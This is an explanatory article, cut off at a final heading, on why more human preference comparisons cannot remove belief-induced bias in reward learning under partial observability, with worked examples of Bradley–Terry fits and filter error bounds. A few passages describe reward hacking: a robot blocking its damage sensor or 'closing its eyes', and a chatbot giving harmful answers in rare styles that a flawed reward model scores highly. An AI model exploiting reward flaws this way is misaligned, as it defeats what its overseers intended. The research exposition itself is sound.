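# Why collecting more human preference comparisons cannot remove a fixed approximation error in reward learning

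## Learning a reward from comparisons when the true state is hidden

Reward learning from human preferences gives a machine a goal that nobody knows how to write down as a formula. People look at two examples of the machine's behaviour and say which is better. A program then searches for a scoring rule, the reward, that accounts for their answers, and the machine trains to score well under that rule. Collecting more answers can reduce one kind of error in the learned reward. But if the program incorrectly models the situations that people compared, more comparisons can leave the resulting error unchanged, just as more responses to a survey don't remove the bias from a skewed question.

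Pollsters know this well. Gallup once compared its own poll on whether American troops should stay in Iraq with an ABC/Washington Post poll from the same few days in June. The ABC/Washington Post poll asked people to choose between restoring order, even if that meant more casualties, and avoiding casualties, even if that meant order was not restored. Gallup worded the choice quite differently, and the two polls produced different estimates of public opinion. Interviewing ten times as many people would have made each estimate more precise, but it would not have made them agree.

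More data also doesn't remove the error caused by a biased sample. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined the Delphi–Facebook survey, which drew about 250,000 responses a week in early 2021. By the end of May, the survey estimated vaccine uptake at 70 percent when the official figure was 53 percent, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). Another poll, with only about 1,000 responses per wave, tracked the official figures well.

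The expected squared error of an estimate is the sum of its variance and its squared bias. If a survey were repeated many times, variance would measure how far the results scatter around their own average, and bias would be the gap between that average and the truth. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is roughly even, the typical scatter is about 1.6 percentage points for a random sample of 1,000 people and about 0.1 points for one of 250,000. Sampling scatter does not explain the 17-point gap in the vaccine survey. In an exchange reproduced in the blog post *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), Kuriwaki agreed that "biases persist even as sample size increases", and added that bias then makes up a growing share of the total error. Judged by total error, he and his co-authors rate the big surveys no more accurate than a random sample of ten people.

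### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the method to modern neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. In some domains, people found comparing clips easier than scoring them. Between half an hour and five hours of comparisons per task was enough for most of the tasks tried. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts comparisons and rankings among the most common types of feedback.

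Learning a reward from such answers requires assuming what form it takes. The simplest assumption is that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of numbers, called features, that describe each moment. For a cleaning robot, the features might be rooms cleaned and vases broken, with a weight of +1 for a room and −2 for a vase. The list of weights is the reward parameter, and μ* denotes the true parameter, which reflects what people want. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of observations and actions of some length T, and its score is the sum of the rewards over its steps.

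The next assumption concerns how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the probability of preferring one trajectory depend only on the difference between the two total rewards. Let φ stand for the feature difference, that is, the summed features of the first trajectory minus those of the second. Then

P(first preferred) = σ(φ·μ*), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 73 percent, and 3 gives 95 percent. Elo chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings in place of the gap in reward.

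Suppose the robot cleans three rooms and breaks a vase in trajectory A, and cleans two rooms and breaks nothing in trajectory B. With weights of 1 per room and −2 per broken vase, the totals are 3 − 2 = 1 for A and 2 for B. The feature difference is one extra room and one extra broken vase, which gives a reward difference of −1, so the model predicts that 27 percent of answers will favour A. Christiano and colleagues added a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is clearly better, whereas under the formula alone the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the reward difference grows.

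Learning runs this calculation backwards. The program knows the feature differences and the answers, and it wants the weights. For any candidate weights μ it can work out how probable each recorded answer would have been, and multiply those probabilities together. Maximum likelihood means choosing the weights for which the product is largest. In practice programs take logarithms and minimise

−Σ [ y·log σ(φ·μ) + (1 − y)·log(1 − σ(φ·μ)) ],

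where the sum runs over all N comparisons and y is 1 if the rater preferred the first trajectory and 0 otherwise. The recipe has barely changed since 2017. *PrefMoE* (2026), a recent method for coping with messy preference data, starts from the same probability formula and the same fit, with a label of 0.5 for ties.

The robot example is simple enough to fit by hand. If 27 percent of raters favour A over B, the weights for a room and a vase must add up to −1, because σ(−1) is 0.27. That equation alone does not determine either weight, but comparisons between trajectories that differ only by one clean room supply the missing information. If 73 percent favour the extra room, a room must be worth +1, so a vase must be worth −2. With only a few answers, chance would skew the percentages and therefore the weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback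 from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that under these assumptions the fitted weights converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate, at least in the directions the comparisons test.

Their proof treats the features as known and fixed. For language models, the features usually come from a pre-trained network with its last layer removed. Zhu and colleagues point out that treating this network as fixed is a simplification, since OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early chat-style model, could keep adjusting it during reward training. The more important assumption here is that the features are known. The hand calculation worked because the program had the right count of rooms and vases in each trajectory.

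### When the robot cannot see the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, and it can check the state of the office only through imperfect perception. Suppose it has a damage sensor that sometimes fires when nothing has broken and sometimes fails to fire when something has. The robot and anyone reading its logs can then count only alarms, not broken vases.

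The standard description of such a situation is a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP). It has a hidden state (here, whether the vase is whole or broken), actions such as driving past the shelf at speed, and observations such as an alarm. Two sets of probabilities make up its world model. The transition model gives the chance of each next state after an action, such as how likely the vase is to fall if the robot takes the corner fast. The observation model gives the chance of each observation in a given state, such as how often the sensor fires when the vase is broken and how often it fires when the vase is whole.

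A program can use a world model to compute a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. The program starts with a prior, such as near-certainty that the vase is whole. After each action, it uses the transition model to shift probability towards the states the action may have caused. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of states that make the observation likely and lower the rest. This belief filter uses only the recorded history and the world model, so a wrong figure for the sensor's false-alarm rate makes the beliefs inaccurate.

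When the count of broken vases is hidden, the features need a substitute for it. The raw alarm is a poor choice because it penalizes the robot for false alarms, and a robot trained on it can do well by blocking the sensor. Amodei and colleagues describe the same failure in a robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes and so closes its eyes. A single best guess is better than the alarm but loses information, because it treats a 51 percent chance of breakage the same as a 99 percent chance.

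The usual answer is to average. If the program cannot know the reward, it can still compute the expected reward, by weighting the reward in each hidden state by the probability of that state. Because the reward is linear, the average passes through the weights:

expected reward = Σ b(s) [φ_r(s,a)·μ*] = [Σ b(s) φ_r(s,a)]·μ*,

where b(s) is the probability of state s and φ_r(s,a) the features of that state together with action a. So it is enough to average the features and leave the weights alone. For a feature that is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 when it is whole, the averaged feature is simply the probability that the vase is broken. Everything from the fully visible case then carries over, with sums of averaged features in place of sums of features.

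Amodei and colleagues note that one can in principle always rewrite the true objective as a reward over actions and observations, by way of beliefs about the hidden state, but that the result often involves long, complicated dependencies and is prohibitively hard to use. Christiano and colleagues mostly avoided the issue. Their reward depended on the current observation, or in Atari on the last four, and in a footnote they suggest using a recurrent network over the whole sequence of observations where that is not enough.

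### One set of beliefs behind the labels, another in the fit

In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study how small errors in the world model used to compute beliefs affect the learned reward. Their learning procedure has two phases.

1. Reconstruct the beliefs. Take the two recorded histories in each comparison, start both from the same prior, and run the belief filter along each with the learned world model. At every step compute the averaged features, add them up over the trajectory, and subtract the second total from the first. The result is the learner's feature difference, φ̃.
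2. Fit the reward. Run maximum likelihood on the labels exactly as before, with φ̃ in the place of φ and a cap r_μ on the length of the weight vector. The output is the learned reward parameter μ̃.

The second phase takes the world model as an input, learned for instance from a separate batch of trajectories in which the hidden states were never recorded, and does not correct it. Each new comparison adds a label, but it also adds a feature difference that contains the same error from the world model. Zolnouri and Cayci also allow any other method of producing beliefs to replace the filter, such as a neural network that maps histories to beliefs directly, because their analysis of the reward needs only a guarantee on how accurate the beliefs are. This is useful because the exact filter requires a lot of computation when there are many states, and an approximation that requires less can add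 errors of its own even if the world model is perfect.

The labels, meanwhile, depend on the correct beliefs. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that a rater prefers the first trajectory with probability σ(φ·μ*), where φ is computed by running the filter on the same history with the true world model. The rater can't see the vase either, but answers as if they knew exactly how reliable the sensor is and updated perfectly on every alarm.

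This assumption idealizes human raters. It also rules out a rater who has information the sensor doesn't capture. Someone who walked through the office and saw the floor would respond to the vase's actual state. Averaging σ over the two possible states does not generally give the same result as applying σ to the average, so the formula would fail even if the rater's beliefs were correct. Under the assumption, raters make no systematic mistakes and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, so any lasting error must come from the learner's side.

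The skewed survey question is an imperfect analogy because here people answer a fair question properly, and the program pairs their answers with slightly wrong descriptions of the options. Given the true weights μ*, the learner predicts that raters favour the first trajectory with probability σ(φ̃·μ*), while the actual frequency is σ(φ·μ*). The true weights therefore fit the data badly for reasons unrelated to chance, and maximum likelihood will generally move away from them to compensate. A learner that overestimates or underestimates the damage sensor's reliability can end up with the wrong penalty for breakage.

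### Three terms in the error

The main theorem of Zolnouri and Cayci bounds the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it has this form:

error in μ̃ ≲ √d / (ρ√N) + T·B_r·ε_b / √ζ + r_μ·√ζ

The first term is the statistical error, or variance, and is the only one of the three that shrinks as the number of comparisons N grows. It also depends on the number of features d, since more weights need more data, and on ρ, which measures how much information a label carries. When reward differences are very large, nearly every rater gives the same answer, so the labels give little information about the size of the difference.

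The second term, the belief-induced bias, depends on the belief error ε_b, which bounds the average distance along a trajectory between the learner's beliefs and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The term multiplies ε_b by the trajectory length T and the maximum feature size B_r, because errors at each step add up over the trajectory and large features magnify them. ε_b depends on how far the learned world model is from the true one.

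The third term, the regularisation term, depends on the cap r_μ on the weights and a positive constant ζ. The analysis adds ζ to the covariance of the features (a table of how much the feature differences vary, and in which directions) so that the mathematics still works when the comparisons give no information about some combination of weights. Reducing ζ shrinks the regularisation term but increases the belief term, which has ζ in its denominator. In the theorem, ζ therefore depends on the size of ε_b. If the beliefs are exactly right, the belief term vanishes, ζ can be arbitrarily small, and the result is essentially the same as in the fully visible case.

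N does not appear in the last two terms, except in a logarithm inside ε_b that comes from requiring accurate beliefs on all 2N trajectories at once. In the body of the paper, Zolnouri and Cayci call the result an upper-bound decomposition and write that more preference samples do not directly reduce these two terms "in this bound", although the abstract's phrase "irreducible model-mismatch bias" suggests that the error itself has a floor. An upper bound guarantees that the error is no larger than some value, but it cannot show that the error is ever that large. A term might remain in the bound only because the proof did not eliminate it. Establishing that the error itself persists requires either a lower bound or a case in which the infinite-data limit, the value the fit settles on as N grows, can be shown to differ from μ*.

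## The sampling error that more comparisons remove

Suppose the learner's world model is perfect, so its feature differences match the ones behind the raters' answers. The only unavoidable error is then the one that comes from having a finite number of answers. Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues bounds it. Leaving out a constant factor and a regularisation term λB², the lemma guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

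‖μ̃ − μ*‖_Σ ≲ √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N) ).

Here N is the number of comparisons and d is the number of weights. The constant γ measures how much information a label gives about the size of a reward difference, and the subscript Σ indicates that the error measure depends on which pairs people compared.

Because N is under a square root, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the comparisons needed. Raising the confidence level requires few extra comparisons. With 100 features, going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence raises d + log(1/δ) from about 103 to 107, which requires about 4 percent more comparisons.

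### Why the error shrinks

Maximum likelihood looks for the weights at which the slope of the loss, its gradient, is zero. Averaged over the comparisons, the gradient at weights μ is

(1/N) Σ [σ(φ·μ) − y]·φ.

Each comparison contributes the predicted probability minus the actual answer, multiplied by the feature difference. If two trajectories differ by one clean room and the true weight is 1, the model with that weight predicts that a rater will pick the trajectory with the extra clean room 73 percent of the time. The prediction is 0.27 too low when the rater picks that trajectory and 0.73 too high when the rater picks the other. The first happens 73 percent of the time and the second 27 percent, so the errors average to zero.

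This cancellation happens only if the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the fit uses the same φ that produced the labels. Wrong beliefs violate the second condition.

With a finite number of answers, the misses don't cancel exactly. A single miss has a standard deviation of 0.44, so the average of N independent misses is typically about 0.44/√N from zero. That is 0.044 for 100 comparisons and 0.022 for 400.

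The error that this leftover gradient causes in the fitted weight depends on the curvature of the loss. Near the true weight, the gradient changes by 0.197 for each unit of weight, because the slope of σ at 1 is 0.73 × 0.27. A leftover gradient of 0.044 therefore shifts the fitted weight by 0.044/0.197, or about 0.23. With 100 comparisons, the fitted weight of a clean room is typically within 0.23 of its true value. With 400 it is within 0.11, and with 10,000 it is within 0.023.

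The general proof follows the same route. Let Δ = μ̃ − μ* be the error. The fitted weights minimise the loss, so their loss is no higher than that of the true weights. Moving from μ* to μ̃ adds at least γ‖Δ‖² to the loss through curvature, and the slope at μ* can offset at most ‖gradient‖·‖Δ‖ of this. Hence γ‖Δ‖² ≤ ‖gradient‖·‖Δ‖, so ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖gradient‖/γ. Sampling noise adds about 1/N to the squared gradient in each of d directions, or about d/N in total, and substituting this into the bound gives the lemma.

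The same rate holds when the reward is not linear. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, considers a general collection of reward functions that includes the true one, with rewards between 0 and 1. The sum of the squared errors in the fitted reward differences over all N comparisons stays below a limit that does not grow with N, so the average squared error falls as 1/N and the typical error as 1/√N.

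### Near-certain choices

The curvature constant in the lemma is

γ = 1 / (2 + e^R + e^(−R)),

where R is the largest reward difference that the assumptions allow. (Zhu and colleagues use 2LB for R in the proof, with L the maximum length of a feature vector and B the cap on the weights; the lemma as printed has LB.) This is the slope of σ at R, and it falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every extra unit of reward difference. The table works out the consequence for a single pair of options that many raters compare.

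| Reward difference | Raters who pick the better option | Curvature | Comparisons needed to estimate the difference to within about 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

At a difference of 5, about one rater in 150 picks the worse option. At 6, about one in 400 does. Only these rare answers distinguish the two cases, so telling them apart takes a great many comparisons. The lemma is even more conservative because it applies the smallest possible curvature to every comparison and does not account for the lower noise of near-certain labels. This is why it contains γ² where the table depends on γ.

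The worst case deteriorates quickly as trajectories get longer. In Zolnouri and Cayci's bound, ρ has the same form as γ, but R is the largest possible difference in total reward, which grows with the trajectory length T. If each step's reward is between −0.1 and 0.1, R is 2 for ten steps and 10 for fifty, and ρ drops from about 0.1 to 0.000045. The total rewards of real pairs of trajectories may differ by far less than R.

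Any guarantee requires some cap on reward differences. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that without one, the worst-case error is infinite however many comparisons are collected. If the true difference is large enough, all N raters agree, and unanimous answers cannot distinguish a difference of 20 from one of 200. Maximum likelihood then has no finite solution, because a larger weight always fits slightly better. A program that imposes a cap or a penalty still returns a number, but Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (BTL is another name for the Bradley–Terry model) that the number's size then mostly reflects the cap or penalty.

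This matters for language models, where one answer is often plainly better than another. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) notes that in earlier guarantees, the number of comparisons needed grew exponentially with the reward range, and that earlier researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable. It disproves the conjecture with an exploration algorithm, SE-POPO.

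Choosing which options to compare can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose two options differ in reward by 10, and a chain of intermediate options divides that gap into ten steps of 1. About 5,100 comparisons per step, or 51,000 in all, measure the gap as precisely as 2.2 million direct comparisons would. This only works if suitable intermediate options exist.

### Lower bounds and sharper rates

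An upper bound on the statistical error does not show whether another method could learn faster. Shah and colleagues studied the case in which each of d items, such as chess players, has its own quality score. They proved that for any method, some true scores make the expected squared error at least a constant times d/N, once N is large enough. Maximum likelihood attains that rate, so another method could improve only the constant. Zhu and colleagues extend the upper bound to arbitrary features and note that a similar argument shows it is optimal.

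Asking for numerical ratings instead of comparisons would not improve the rate either. Shah and colleagues found that the error depends on d and N in the same way for both, even though a comparison yields at most one bit of information. Whether ratings or comparisons are better depends on how noisy people's answers are.

The sharpest recent bound, from Li and Xu, holds for any fixed set of comparisons and doesn't require a cap on the fitted weights. Earlier bounds on the ordinary distance between learned and true weights used the number of features multiplied by the uncertainty in the least-tested direction. Li and Xu instead add up the uncertainties in all the directions. Suppose the comparisons are equally informative about 99 of 100 directions and a hundredth as informative about the last, so the uncertainty there is 100 times as large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound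 on the squared error is proportional to 100 × 100 = 10,000, and the new one to 99 + 100 = 199. Li and Xu also prove a lower bound of the same form, which matches their upper bound up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the largest reward difference.

The improvement applies only above a minimum number of comparisons, which grows faster than the number of features d (between d^1.5 and d²). Part of the reason is that maximum likelihood has a small systematic bias even when the features are exact. That bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the random error, so collecting more data eventually makes it negligible.

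In an appendix on nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound with a constant term that does not vanish as N grows, and they leave open whether a better analysis could remove it. The term probably comes only from the proof, because they also show that the true weights minimise the loss when data are unlimited, and *Greedy Sampling* shows that the error in reward differences falls to zero for a general class.

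### What the comparisons never test

The lemma measures error with the covariance-weighted norm. For an error v in the weights,

‖v‖²_Σ = (1/N) Σ (φ·v)²,

which is the average squared error in the predicted reward differences of the pairs that people compared. Errors that don't affect those pairs count for nothing.

If one option in every pair had one more clean room and one more broken vase than the other, the labels would determine only the sum of the two weights, −1. Weights of −3 for a clean room and +2 for a broken vase would fit as well as the true ones, and their error in the norm would be zero, but a robot trained on them would break vases. A million more such pairs would determine the sum very precisely but still leave the individual weights unknown. Similarly, if two chess leagues never play each other, more matches within each league can't show which league is stronger.

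A direction that the comparisons test very rarely is almost as bad. Zhu and colleagues show this in their Theorem 3.9 with a choice among four actions, where the true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Raters compare actions 1 and 2 in all but one of the N comparisons, and actions 2 and 3 once. The many comparisons reveal the second weight, since actions 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature. Only the single comparison of actions 2 and 3 gives information about the first weight, and the rater in that comparison prefers action 2, the worse one, with probability 27 percent. If that happens, the fit raises the first weight until the cap stops it, at about +1.4 when N is large. Actions 1 and 2 then look best, so a greedy policy, which takes the action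 with the highest learned reward, picks one of them and loses at least 1 compared with action 4.

The expected loss is at least 0.1 for every N above 1 according to the theorem, although the written proof covers only N above 500. The loss in this example settles near 0.27 for large N. This is compatible with Lemma 3.1 because an error of 2.4 in the first weight affects only one comparison in N. Its contribution to the norm is therefore 2.4/√N, which shrinks as N grows even though the weight stays wrong.

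A pessimistic policy avoids the mistake by scoring each action by the lowest reward it gets under any weights consistent with the data, up to the error bound. Action 1 keeps a large penalty because its reward depends on the first weight, which the comparisons barely test. Action 4's reward depends only on the second weight, so its penalty shrinks as comparisons accumulate, even though no rater saw it. The pessimistic policy's loss falls as 1/√N.

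Pessimism works here because the comparisons cover the features of the best action. Without that coverage, a pessimistic policy can pass over a good action for lack of evidence. The greedy policy's failure also depends on the deciding pair appearing only once, however large N is. If that pair made up a fixed 1 percent of the comparisons, the first weight would converge too, although reaching a given accuracy would take about a hundred times as many comparisons as it would if every comparison tested that weight.

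Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues address the question of how rare is too rare in a summary, on the forum LessWrong, of their paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML. They study what they call error–regret mismatch, in which a reward model has low error on its training data but the policy that maximises it has high regret. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

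The paper's first result is that a small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, provided the training data give every combination of situation and action some probability. But the permitted error is proportional to the probability of the rarest combination. If that probability is one in a million, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below about 0.00000007 of the reward range. If the error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, and there is no generalisation between similar cases, that would take on the order of 10¹⁴ comparisons.

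Conversely, for any fixed error tolerance, the guarantee fails if a bad policy's behaviour is rare enough in the training data. One example is a chatbot that gives harmful answers with every space replaced by a cat emoji. Such answers are very rare in training, so a reward model could assign them high reward with almost no effect on its measured error, and a policy trained on that model could learn to produce them. If there are enough separate harmful styles, no training distribution can cover them all.

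This worst-case analysis shows that a bad reward model with low error exists, but it does not estimate how likely training is to produce one. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case, and they leave open how much of the observed misbehaviour the mismatch explains.

Training a policy also changes which answers the reward model needs to score accurately. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model that is too simple to match human preferences everywhere. When it is fitted to the original language model's answers, it learns the best approximation for those answers. As training shifts the language model towards different answers, a different approximation becomes best, and the reward model will not learn it from the original model's answers, however much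 data is collected.

One remedy is to collect comparisons of the new answers. Ackermann and colleagues avoid the need for new labels by giving more weight to existing comparisons whose answers the current model is more likely to produce. In their experiments on summarisation and chatbot data, this outperformed standard training. The method still needs relevant comparisons in the existing data, and its estimate is noisy if a few comparisons carry most of the weight.

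To fill gaps in coverage, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people about the pairs whose feature differences the existing data cover least. In the four-action example, the next question would then be about a pair that tests the first weight. A few hundred such comparisons would settle that weight's sign almost beyond doubt, whereas repeating the earlier questions would never correct the error.

Choosing different pairs does not correct a belief error, because the learner computes the features of every new pair with the same world model.

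## How an imperfect world model produces lasting errors in beliefs

The belief filter starts from a prior and repeats three operations at every step of a trajectory. Let b(s) be the current probability of hidden state s, a the recorded action, and o the observation that follows it. P(s′ | s, a) is the transition model and Φ(o | s′) is the observation model (Φ is unrelated to the feature difference φ).

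1. Predict. For each possible next state s′, add up the ways of getting there: p(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·b(s), summed over s.
2. Reweight. Multiply p(s′) by Φ(o | s′), the probability of observing o in that state.
3. Normalise. Divide every result by their total, so that the new beliefs add up to 1.

At every step, a wrong transition probability introduces error into the prediction, and a wrong sensor probability introduces error into the reweighting and the total used to normalise it.

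Suppose the office robot has a 10 percent chance of breaking an intact vase each time it drives fast round the corner. Its damage sensor fires 80 percent of the time when the vase is broken and 10 percent of the time when it is intact. The robot's learned model has the correct 80 percent detection rate, but puts the chance of breakage at 5 percent and the false-alarm rate at 20 percent. The robot starts with an intact vase, drives fast round the corner twice, and records an alarm each time.

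| Probability that the vase is broken | Correct model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% |
| After the first corner | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| After the first alarm | 47.1% | 17.4% |
| After the second corner | 52.4% | 21.5% |
| After the second alarm | 89.8% | 52.3% |

The 47.1 percent is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), where 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 is the weight for a broken vase and 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 is the weight for a whole one. With two states, the distance between two beliefs is the difference in the probability they give to a broken vase, so the belief error is 0.297 after the first alarm and 0.375 after the second.

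If the program had switched to the correct model after the first alarm, it would have reached 73.4 percent after the second. The error left over from the first step therefore accounts for 16.4 points of the final gap, and using the wrong model a second time adds the other 21.1.

### How errors can build up

The old error shrank in this example, but it can also grow. *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2019) gives a case with three hidden states in which one belief is (5%, 65%, 30%) and the other is (20%, 65%, 15%), a distance of 0.15. One observation never occurs in the third state, so after seeing it, both beliefs rule out that state and reweight the other two. The probability of the first state becomes 19 percent in one belief and 48 percent in the other, which nearly doubles the distance. Averaged over all possible observations, the distance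 rises from 0.15 to 0.19. Both filters use the same correct sensor model, so Bayes' rule alone produces the increase.

Belief error can build up much more if the hidden state never changes. Suppose the vase is already broken and the robot stands still. At each step, the sensor sounds an alarm with probability 40 percent if the vase is broken and 10 percent if it is whole, but the learned model uses 80 percent instead of 40. Ten typical steps contain four alarms and six silences. With the correct model, each alarm multiplies the odds of breakage by 4 and each silence multiplies them by 2/3, so the ten steps raise the odds about 22-fold. With the learned model, the factors are 8 and 2/9, so the same steps cut the odds in half. As the trajectory gets longer, the probability the program assigns to the vase being whole approaches 1, and so does the belief error.

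This happens only when the mistake about the sensor is large. With a smaller mistake, say 60 percent instead of 40, the odds would still grow and the program would end up certain of the right answer. If the world doesn't change, the effect of a modest model error can therefore disappear, but a large error can leave the program completely wrong.

### Why errors level off when the world keeps changing

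Chigansky and van Handel (2007), in *Model robustness of finite state nonlinear filtering over the infinite time horizon*, explain why errors don't keep building up in many other cases. Running a filter with an approximate model is equivalent to running the correct filter and making a small error after every step. Many filters "forget" their starting point, meaning that if two copies start with different beliefs but receive the same observations, their beliefs converge at an exponential rate. The effect of each small error shrinks at that rate too, so the total error stays bounded however long the trajectory is.

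The vase example without a sensor shows this exactly. At each step, a whole vase has a 20 percent chance of breaking, and staff have a 30 percent chance of replacing a broken one. If the program uses the correct probabilities but starts with the wrong belief, its error halves at every step and falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps.

Now suppose the program starts with the correct belief but puts the breakage probability at 10 percent. The correct belief that the vase is broken settles at 40 percent, while the program's settles at 25 percent. Half of the old error still disappears at each step, but the wrong breakage rate adds 7.5 points of new error. The error therefore settles at 7.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 15 points and stays there permanently. This size can be calculated directly from the two models, without using an upper bound.

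Chigansky and van Handel prove a bound with the same structure in continuous time, for the case where every state can change directly into every other. The bound has one term for a wrong starting belief, one for wrong transition rates and one for a wrong observation function. The first term goes to zero over time, while the other two remain.

Results on filtering with a wrong model predate Zolnouri and Cayci's paper, although they write that existing results on filter stability mainly concern the starting belief. Chigansky and van Handel cite four earlier papers on the discrete-time case, and *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) includes a bound on the effect of a wrong transition matrix. Zolnouri and Cayci add a bound with explicit constants for the case where the transition and observation models are both wrong, in a form they can carry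 through to the learned reward.

### Overlap between rows

How fast a filter forgets depends on how strongly the current state affects the next one. The transition model for one action can be written as a table with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. The overlap between two rows is the sum of the smaller entry in each column. It ranges from 0, when the rows have no possible next state in common, to 1, when they are identical. In a four-state example from Zolnouri and Cayci, the first two rows are (0.23, 0.07, 0.18, 0.52) and (0.12, 0.13, 0.41, 0.34), so their overlap is 0.12 + 0.07 + 0.18 + 0.34 = 0.71.

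The Dobrushin coefficient κ_P is the smallest overlap between any two rows, over all actions and all parameter values the analysis allows. The prediction operation multiplies the distance between two beliefs by at most 1 − κ_P. In the vase example with replacement, the true rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7) and overlap by 0.5, which is why the error halved.

The second coefficient, κ_Φ, is the smallest overlap between two rows of the observation table, which lists the probability of each observation in each hidden state. It is 1 for a useless sensor and 0 for a sensor that can tell at least two of the states apart with certainty. McDonald and Yüksel prove that reweighting and normalising multiply the distance by at most 2 − κ_Φ on average. In their three-state case, that limit is 1.8 and the actual factor is 1.24.

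Multiplying the two limits gives the most that a full filter step can do to an old error. If

(1 − κ_P)(2 − κ_Φ) < 1,

the effect of a wrong starting belief decays exponentially on average. For a wrong model, Zolnouri and Cayci need the stricter condition

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

The difference arises because the proof splits the error of one step into three parts: the effect of the wrong sensor model, the effect of the wrong transition model, and the old error carried forward. The third part gives the factor that McDonald and Yüksel found. The available bounds on the first two parts apply to observations drawn with the probabilities implied by the learner's current belief, but the real observations follow the correct belief. Switching from one set of probabilities to the other adds at most (1 − κ_P)(1 − κ_Φ) times the old error, and the proof includes this term twice.

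| Overlap of transition rows, κ_P | κ_Φ needed for a wrong starting belief | κ_Φ needed for a wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.89 | above 0.96 |
| 0.3 | above 0.57 | above 0.86 |
| 0.5 | any above 0 | above 0.67 |
| 0.71 | any | above 0.18 |
| 0.75 | any | any above 0 |

A better sensor makes both conditions harder to meet, because the more clearly it separates the states, the less its rows overlap. This is an artifact of the proof. If a sensor reveals the state exactly, one observation removes any error in the starting belief, yet the formula gives κ_Φ = 0 and the largest possible expansion factor. McDonald and Yüksel trace this to a step in their proof that doesn't account for how informative the observation is. A filter can lose the error in its starting belief either because randomness in the state transitions erases the effect of the past or because the sensor keeps revealing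 the state, and their proof covers only the first. The condition is therefore sufficient for stability but not necessary.

### The bound on belief error

Theorem 4.1 of Zolnouri and Cayci covers worlds with finitely many states and observations, where the transition and observation probabilities are log-linear. Each possible next state gets a score, a weighted sum of features, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The observation model works the same way. Both filters start from the same correct prior and process the same recorded actions and observations.

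Let e_t be the expected belief error after t steps. Adding up the three parts of the one-step error gives

e_(t+1) ≤ α·e_t + c, with c = B·[δ_w + ½(3 − 2κ_Φ)·δ_θ].

Here δ_w and δ_θ are the distances between the learned and true parameters of the observation and transition models, and B is the largest size that a feature vector in either model can have. The number c bounds the new error per step. Since e_0 = 0, the first step gives at most c, the second at most c + αc, the third at most c + αc + α²c, and so on. The sum of this series is the theorem:

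e_t ≤ c·(1 − α^t) / (1 − α).

If α is below 1, the right-hand side never exceeds c/(1 − α). Halving the parameter errors halves c and therefore the bound, but the bound does not shrink over time.

In the four-state example, the transition rows overlap by between 0.71 and 0.79, and the observation rows by between 0.32 and 0.75. With κ_P = 0.71 and κ_Φ = 0.32, α is 0.29 × 3.04, or about 0.88. The bound on the belief error is c after one step, 3.9c after five, 6.1c after ten and 8.1c after 25, and it levels off at about 8.4c. The error from a wrong starting belief alone would fade much faster, at least halving at each step, because the factor in the weaker condition is 0.29 × 1.68, or about 0.49.

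Suppose the parameter errors are small enough that no row of either learned table differs from the true one by more than half a percentage point of probability (Bδ_w = Bδ_θ = 0.01). Then c is about 0.022, and the bound on the error in beliefs levels off at 0.18, or 18 percentage points. Some of this amplification may be real, but some comes from using worst-case factors at every step.

### From one moment to a whole trajectory

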